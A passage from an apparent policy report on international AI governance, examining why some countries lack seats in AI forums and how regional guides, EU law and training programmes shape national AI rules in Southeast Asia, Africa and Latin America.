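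The comparison is seriously flawed because it picks three countries that succeeded, while dozens of small states gained no seat. Comparing the six with Laos, Burundi and Nepal instead would suggest that being large helps. A fairer test would take every country that had set up an institute or offered to host by 2024 and count how many gained seats. India had done both by early 2026 but still wasn't in the network at the last published count, so an offer may need to come before the founders settle the membership.

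Some seats also allow a country to do more than others. Rwanda appears in two of the seven initiatives, both times as a signatory to a summit text, and has no panel member or place in the network. It has had a say mainly through the summit it hosted. Kenya, by contrast, has a standing role in two organisations whose leading members are rivals.

### China

China is a separate case because it has AI capability. It is second only to the United States in notable AI models and has a safety institute, yet it was party to only two of the seven initiatives and is not in the network of safety institutes.

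Technical requirements can't explain this, and an objection to the principles can't fully explain it either. In 2019 China accepted a G20 text that drew on the OECD's principles, so it had agreed to much of the same language in a forum where it was already a member.

Geopolitical rivalry is the most likely reason China is not in the network. The founders are mostly American allies, and the network's work requires them to share methods for finding dangerous abilities in AI models. Members may not want to show China how they test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. This is an inference, because the published membership lists give no reason for leaving China out. China may also have chosen to keep some distance, since it attended the Bletchley Park summit but did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement.

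The UN's panel, by contrast, has two Chinese members: Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, an AI expert who also works on policy. Rivalry matters less in a body that selects individuals, with the whole General Assembly voting on the list, than in a club of governments.

China responded to its position by founding an organisation, which few of the six could afford to do. Building more capacity will not be enough to get the six into every forum, because a government can have excellent testers and still be unwelcome.

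### Absence by choice

Some governments are absent by choice. The clearest evidence is WAICO, which was open to any willing government. Bangladesh chose only to observe it, and India, the Philippines and Singapore are not among its identified founders, although all four had the wealth, staff and values to qualify.

India's reasons probably include its rivalry with China and its ambition to lead the Global South. Singh also told the Geneva meeting that the UN was the right place to build consensus on AI governance, which is a reason to prefer it to any smaller group. But ministers addressing the UN are likely to praise it, so the remark is only modest evidence of India's motives.

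Other cases are unclear. The Philippines and Indonesia could have sought to adopt the OECD principles, as Egypt did. They may be absent because they saw no benefit, because nobody encouraged them, or because the paperwork never reached a minister. Lists of invitations and refusals would settle many of these cases, but hosts seldom publish them.

A government that stays out of a testing network to avoid taking sides gives up a chance to have its languages tested. This may be sensible for a ministry with few staff, but it still leaves the country's people with less protection.

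### How well each explanation holds up

This section ranks the explanations from best to least supported. It treats a lack of seats separately from limited influence, because several explanations that don't explain the lack of seats could still plausibly explain the limited influence.

| Explanation | Missing seats | Weak voice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat per state | Strong for India, weaker for the rest | Not relevant | Arithmetic from membership lists |
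| Gates | Strong for invitations and early contacts, weak for wealth, OECD ties and values | Plausible | Membership lists; hosts' motives mostly unstated |
| No safety institute | Partial, and only for the testing network | Plausible | Membership lists, with India and Kenya as counterexamples |
| Non-alignment | Weak, since hedging governments tend to join more forums | Plausible | Opinion, mostly contradicted by membership lists |
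| Growth and jobs first | Weak | Plausible, as a guide to which forums a state favours | Official statements |
| Small staffs | Weak | Plausible | Opinion only |
| Frontier agendas | Weak | Plausible | Opinion, and one summit that only partly fits |
| No Asia-wide body | Weak | Possible | Regional counts point the other way |

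## Whether regional research, training and dialogue change which norms are adopted

Governments sometimes adopt AI rules they had no part in writing, so a country's absence from negotiations doesn't determine which rules it ends up with. Regional guides, courses and research networks offer another way to spread norms, through a country's own officials and researchers. Their effect on national law is hard to detect so far. Most ASEAN governments with AI policies had started on them before the ASEAN guide appeared, and Vietnam's binding AI law is closer to the EU's than to the guide. Public accounts of training programmes mostly describe activities and plans, rather than whether the courses changed any rules.

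### Three theories of how norms spread

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a "norm life cycle" with three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views on how states should behave, persuade a first group of governments to adopt a norm. The norm then cascades as other governments adopt it to gain legitimacy, fit in or win esteem, even without pressure at home. In the last stage, officials take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

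A norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, for example, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64. The New Delhi declaration, with 90 countries, is well past that number, but the Council of Europe's AI convention, with 21 signatories, is far short of it. This suggests that general language on access to AI has spread but binding rules have not. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain critical states. For rules on frontier AI, those states are the United States and China, so the support of 64 others might change little.

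Regional programmes could matter most in the first stage, by giving advocates a platform and training the professionals who later run ministries. The theory's examples include the Mediterranean cleanup, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya objects that such theories give too much credit to the outsiders who promote norms and too little to the local actors who receive them. He argues that local actors usually reshape a foreign idea to fit their existing beliefs, grafting it onto a norm they already hold and pruning the parts that conflict with that norm. He calls this process localisation. It is more likely where existing norms are strong and where respected insiders champion the idea without looking like agents of a foreign power.

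Acharya tested his theory on two proposals that ASEAN considered in the 1990s. Members accepted a European idea of "common security", which its advocates had recast as "cooperative security", and ASEAN took the central role in a new security forum for the wider region. The other proposal, to loosen the rule against members interfering in one another's affairs, failed and produced only weak policy instruments. By analogy, ASEAN is likely to accept shared AI principles but reject a regional regulator that could overrule its members.

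The theory of localisation is hard to disprove, because almost any mixture of foreign and local wording can count as an example after the fact. A fair test would have to predict which parts of a foreign rule a region will remove.

The Brussels Effect leaves the smallest role for regional dialogue. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU spreads its rules without needing other governments' cooperation. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) distinguished a *de facto* effect, where companies follow EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper, from a *de jure* effect, where foreign governments copy the rules. The effect requires a large market, capable regulators, the political will to set strict rules, targets that can't move elsewhere (such as consumers), and products that are costly to vary by market. Governments with few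 skilled staff also have a practical reason to copy EU rules, which are detailed and available in many languages.

Two of these conditions look doubtful for AI. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warns that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a source of norms. Schwab and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether AI developers can cheaply vary what they offer in each market.

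Early evidence of a *de facto* effect is thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers still use terms from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the EU AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. However, developers don't normally describe their safety testing in privacy policies, so the study could miss changes the Act caused elsewhere.

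The theories lead to different expectations about AI rules:

| Theory | What should happen | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | Rules spread slowly, then quickly once enough states, including critical ones, adopt them | Many governments adopt a rule and others still don't follow |
| Localisation | Regions keep the parts of outside rules that fit local norms and drop the rest | Governments copy whole laws, or reject them outright |
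| Brussels Effect | Companies apply EU rules abroad, and governments later copy them | Companies run separate versions, and few governments copy |

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes another possibility, in which the EU AI Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other. Under that account, it would be normal for a country to borrow from the EU, South Korea and a regional guide at once.

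### What counts as evidence of influence

Four kinds of evidence can help to separate these explanations. Timing is the simplest, because a regional text can't have caused a policy that a government had already finished. Timing evidence can rule out a cause but can't establish one. Drafts also circulate before publication, so officials may have learned from regional talks months before the final text appeared.

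Explicit citation is stronger evidence, though governments may cite a regional text out of courtesy. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a subtler sign, that governments tend to justify themselves when they depart from a norm they recognise. If an Indonesian ministry explained why it had departed from the ASEAN guide, its explanation would show that the guide carried some weight.

Shared wording is evidence of a connection between two documents only if the words are distinctive. Many texts promise transparency and fairness, so two that both do so may be unrelated. "General-purpose AI" is a better marker, because Schwab and colleagues trace its use as a regulatory concept to the EU AI Act. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in their study of 20 jurisdictions don't define it, so the concept has had little uptake in binding law. But some of those instruments predate the Act and could not have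 used its definition.

Wording can also pass through several texts. Okolo and Raji cite research by Silva and colleagues which found that the African Union's strategy shares some linguistic features with the EU AI Act. A Ghanaian policy that echoed the strategy might therefore contain European wording indirectly.

The best evidence would be a comparison with a similar country that the regional text or programme did not reach. Such a country can be difficult to find. For example, all of UNESCO's member states negotiated its 2021 Recommendation, so almost no country can serve as the comparison.

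### From the ASEAN guide to national rules

An EU regulation binds governments and companies directly, without needing a national law, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. ASEAN's guide (2024) has legal force only if a national government gives it some. It is for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI outside the military, with some recommendations for governments. ISEAS (2023), a research institute in Singapore, noted before the guide appeared that ASEAN has no regional legislature like the European Parliament.

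The guide can't explain why six ASEAN members began writing AI policies, because they had started before ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in February 2024. ISEAS listed the six in June 2023: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. In July 2024, ASEAN (2024) listed the same six as the members with national AI policies. The guide could still have influenced what they wrote later.

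The ASEAN guide's effect should be easiest to see in the other four countries that belonged to ASEAN at the time: Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia* includes Brunei among the countries with voluntary frameworks for AI risk. Brunei was not on the 2024 list, so it is the most promising place to look for the guide's influence. Testing this would require comparing the wording of Brunei's framework with the ASEAN guide and with Singapore's earlier framework.

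Singapore may have influenced ASEAN more than the reverse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* (2025) describes Singapore's framework as a ready-to-use tool for deploying AI responsibly, and ASEAN's as practical guidance for organisations that develop and deploy AI. Malaysia's and Indonesia's frameworks put more emphasis on ethical principles. If ASEAN's guide is largely a regional version of Singapore's approach, Singapore is the sort of credible insider that Acharya thinks an idea needs.

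#### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly adopted an AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It was the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia and draws on the EU AI Act, according to *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). Tran Van Son, a deputy director in the science ministry's digital technology institute, said the law offered more safety than South Korea's and promoted development as Japan's does.

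Vietnam's AI law and the ASEAN guide both use low, medium and high risk levels, but they define them differently. In the ASEAN guide, a system's level depends on how likely and how serious the harm could be, according to One Asia Lawyers (2026). Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law* describes a medium-risk system in Vietnam as one that might confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. The EU's "limited risk" category deals with much the same problem, so Vietnam's law shares much of its substance with the EU's.

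The detailed rules also look European. Dang and Le write in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* that the government has listed nearly 50 high-risk systems and that each must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before anyone uses it. For some, only a registered or recognised organisation can do the assessment. The ASEAN guide doesn't define which systems are high-risk. A Vietnamese hospital that wants to use diagnostic software on the list would have to make sure it had passed this assessment, while a hospital following the guide could make its own judgement.

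Vietnam did not copy the whole European model. Its list includes systems for ethnic and religious affairs, which are not a separate category in the EU's list. Le quotes one industry expert who contrasts Vietnam's fault-based liability with the EU's harm-based approach, and lawyers who say the broad wording of the bans gives local authorities extensive powers. The law also includes a chapter on infrastructure and national AI sovereignty and gives AI companies the highest level of incentives available, according to Vietnam News Agency's *AI Law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. This combination fits localisation well, but the foreign model seems to have come from the EU rather than ASEAN.

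Domestic politics best explains the timing of Vietnam's AI law. Communist Party chief To Lam has promoted technology as a way to make Vietnam a high-income country by 2045, and the government passed several technology laws in quick succession. Officials drafted the AI law in three months, and an industry group complained that it had too little time to comment. A tight deadline leaves little time for regional dialogue and makes detailed foreign templates more attractive, which is consistent with Bradford's explanation of why governments copy them.

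A clause-by-clause comparison could test this reading, since *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (Viet Nam News, 2026) provides the opening articles in English. The case for European influence would be much stronger if passages matched the EU Act closely and the ASEAN guide only in general principles.

#### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry issued its AI ethics guidelines as a circular in December 2023, before ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN guide in February 2024. The published guide therefore can't have shaped the circular, although Indonesian officials could have picked up ideas during the ASEAN talks. Indonesia later announced plans for a regulation on AI use, according to the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*. The guide may still matter there if the regulation adopts its risk assessments, so the regulation would be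 a better test of the guide's influence than the ethics guidelines.

Malaysia is closer to the voluntary approach that ASEAN recommends, but the similarity may come from its own earlier policy. Its National AI Roadmap for 2021–25 had already promoted responsible AI (National Bureau of Asian Research, 2025). Malaysia has since set up a national AI office, and in March 2026 it launched a platform for AI standards, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026).

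Voluntary guidance can also fail for practical reasons. ISEAS (2024) warned that the checks in the ASEAN guide would cost small businesses disproportionately more and that companies might not find enough skilled people to run them. Few companies might therefore use the guide even if a ministry fully endorsed it.

The clearest effect of ASEAN's dialogue is on ASEAN itself. Its supplement on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025) added policy recommendations on incident reporting and testing, with examples from Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand. ASEAN has also planned an AI safety network. Acharya treats new tasks and instruments of this kind as signs of localisation, provided the organisation keeps its original goals. ASEAN has extended its work to AI safety without gaining any power over its members.

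### African strategies and bills

Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies in July 2025, a year after the African Union published its continental strategy. That is 24% of the Union's 55 members. The list doesn't give dates, so it can't show how many governments started after the Union did. Two of the listed countries, Kenya and Nigeria, already had AI bills from 2023.

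The original Nigerian and Kenyan bills can't have followed a strategy from 2024. The Nigerian bill includes principles on human rights, transparency and fairness. It leaves out sustainability and inclusive growth, which are in the OECD principles and central to the African Union's approach, so it doesn't seem to be modelled directly on either. Kenya's bill would create a society to promote ethical AI and robotics and would require licences. The Robotics Society of Kenya proposed the text, so its aims as a domestic professional group explain the licensing requirement better than any regional norm does.

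Nigeria's AI bills are a useful test of regional influence because they are still changing. Four consolidated bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024, five months after the African Union published its AI strategy. If later versions add the strategy's distinctive concerns, such as damage from data centres or the loss of indigenous knowledge, the strategy would be a plausible source, whereas any EU-style risk levels would more likely come from the EU.

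The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is too recent to judge fairly. Governments endorsed it in 2025, so they had at most seven months to reflect it in the strategies on Okolo and Raji's list. The 49 endorsements show only that the African Union can assemble a common position quickly.

### Latin American bills and the pull of EU law

The EU-style risk levels in the Chilean and Mexican bills can't have come from the Santiago Declaration of 2023, which has no risk levels. The declaration might still have helped shape the bills' general aims. It adopted UNESCO's ten principles, so a bill that listed them could have taken them from either UNESCO or the declaration.

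*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how EU rules could enter national law in the region. Guatemalan companies that want to sell in Europe would first have to comply with the EU's AI rules, and would then lobby their own government to impose the same rules on their competitors. This prediction requires enough Guatemalan companies to sell AI products in Europe for their lobbying to matter. Records of who asked for each clause would be much better evidence of this process than the similarity of the final laws.

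Other European countries with close ties to the EU have not all taken the same approach to AI law. Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its domestic law, while Switzerland plans to update existing laws to reflect the Council of Europe's convention. Norway is weak evidence that countries copy EU law voluntarily, because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most of the EU's single-market law.

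The table compares the explanations for each outcome:

| Outcome | Regional text | UNESCO | EU | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law | Weak, mainly shared labels | Possible for broad principles | Strong for structure | Strong for timing, bans and industry support |
| Indonesia's ethics guidelines | Weak, because of timing | Possible | Weak | Plausible |
| Malaysia's voluntary guidelines | Plausible for later measures | Possible | Weak | Plausible, since the roadmap came first |
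| Nigeria's and Kenya's 2023 bills | None on the original drafts | Possible for broad principles | Weak | Strong for Kenya, plausible for Nigeria |
| Chile's and Mexico's bills | Weak for risk levels | Possible for broad principles | Strong for risk levels | Plausible |

The UNESCO column has no strong entries because UNESCO's principles are so widely shared that finding them in a text doesn't show they came from there. The other entries suggest that governments turn to the EU when they want enforceable rules and use regional texts mostly for shared aims. But the table covers only a handful of countries, and drafting records could change several entries.

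### Dialogue

Regional dialogue might work too slowly for its effects to appear in the first round of laws. Finnemore and Sikkink think repeated contact between officials and experts on practical tasks can build trust and gradually change what participants consider normal. Schwab and colleagues cite a similar idea from Hodes, "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments turn into shared assessments and standards that companies come to treat like regulation.

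Dialogue that stays at general discussion is unlikely to change which norms are adopted. Bąk and colleagues want the UN Dialogue to have a short list of workstreams, named and regionally balanced leaders, a regular reporting cycle and a formal way to submit evidence. They suggest a possible model in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records. The same requirements would make regional meetings easier to assess, since a researcher could check which recommendations each government had accepted and what it did next.

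### Training and research programmes

UNESCO's readiness assessments are the most direct attempt to turn an international AI text into national policy. A government answers detailed questions about its laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure, and the result is a country report with recommendations. The report is an output of the programme, whereas an outcome would be a change such as a ministry adopting a recommendation it would otherwise have ignored. Governments volunteer for these assessments, so those that complete one were probably more interested in AI policy to begin with.

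Research programmes have the same problem. Schwab and colleagues produced their comparison of 20 jurisdictions in a summer cohort of the AI Governance Taskforce, run by Arcadia Impact. The paper and its open data could help legislators find gaps in their rules, but their publication doesn't show that any legislator has used them. Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* is a series with one online event on Southeast Asia and commentaries on Africa, the Pacific and the Caribbean, all from 2025. These may have informed officials, but counting them doesn't show that they did.

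The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, has clearer links to policy. Its founding partners include Digital Futures Lab in India, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). It planned five projects for its first year:

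- **Languages:** benchmarks for AI systems in several languages
- **Gender:** a classification of gender-related harms for use in incident reports
- **Procurement:** guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- **Evaluation methods:** new approaches, tested on AI's effects on labour markets
- **Health:** an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians

The procurement project is the most likely to change rules, because a health ministry could put the guidelines into its next contract without waiting for parliament. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that there was no penalty for being unsafe. A ministry can create one through a contract that lets it withhold payment if a system fails its tests.

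The health and language projects could also give governments evidence that foreign developers lack. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described how a local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss an emergency. But the task is large. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50, or at most 2.5%.

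The network may also be able to reach the UN through Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre and sits on the UN Scientific Panel. If the panel's next annual report cites the network's evaluations, that would show regional research informing an international assessment. At the launch, Ravindran warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. If they compete for the same few experts, a region could end up with more organisations but no more research.

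The plans for the New Delhi network and Bąk and colleagues' case for training regulators and judges make it plausible that such programmes change norms. But neither compares trained officials with similar untrained ones, so they don't measure an effect. A programme's size doesn't show its effect either. Pakistan plans to train one million people, but a fellowship for 20 regulators might do more to change a law.

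### How to measure an effect

A basic record of a training programme would include its full cost, how many people completed it, and where they worked one and two years later. Location matters as well as job title. A Kenyan graduate who joins her country's communications ministry may help write its AI rules, while one who joins a London laboratory may have more effect on an AI model and less on Kenyan law.

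Even a complete record can mislead without a comparison group. Suppose that a fellowship costs $400,000 and admits 40 people, 16 of whom work on AI policy two years later. The cost per person in such a job seems to be:

$400,000 ÷ 16 = $25,000

Now suppose that 10 of 40 similar people who didn't attend also work on AI policy. The fellowship would have added only about six people to the field:

$400,000 ÷ (16 − 10) ≈ $67,000

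Organisers could find a comparison group among their own applicants. If they score every application before choosing, they can compare those who only just got in with those who only just missed out. The two groups should have nearly the same ability and interest. A lottery among borderline candidates would be better, because chance alone would decide who attended. Rejected applicants may take another course, so the organisers should ask both groups what training they received.

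A single fellowship would usually be too small for a firm answer. In the example, 40% of those admitted and 25% of those rejected work on AI policy, a difference of 15 percentage points. With 40 people in each group, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.20, or 20 points

The true effect could therefore be zero. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would fall to about nine points, so pooling data from five fellowships of this size could reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them. The fellowships would have to ask the same questions and publish their results even if they were disappointing.

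Jobs are still only a step towards norms. To measure the effect on rules, a donor could train officials from 20 ministries in two waves and choose at random which ten go first. Before starting, researchers would pick a few specific provisions, such as compulsory incident reporting, and record which ministries had them in a draft or a law. Suppose that the number with incident reporting rises from two to five in the first group, and from two to four in the second group before its training begins. Then:

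effect of training = (5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1 ministry

Researchers who only compared before and after would have credited the course with three. One ministry out of ten could also be chance, so researchers would need to read successive drafts and ask officials why they added each provision, which could also show whether the idea came from the course, the EU or a regional guide.

Influence between neighbours is harder to deal with. If a trained Kenyan official shares a draft with a colleague in Uganda whose ministry is waiting for the second wave of training, both countries may adopt the provision, and the comparison would understate the effect of the course. Researchers could reduce the problem by training whole regions in turn, but there are few regions to compare, and each has its own politics. They could also ask officials in the waiting ministries where their drafts came from, which would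 at least show how often this happens.
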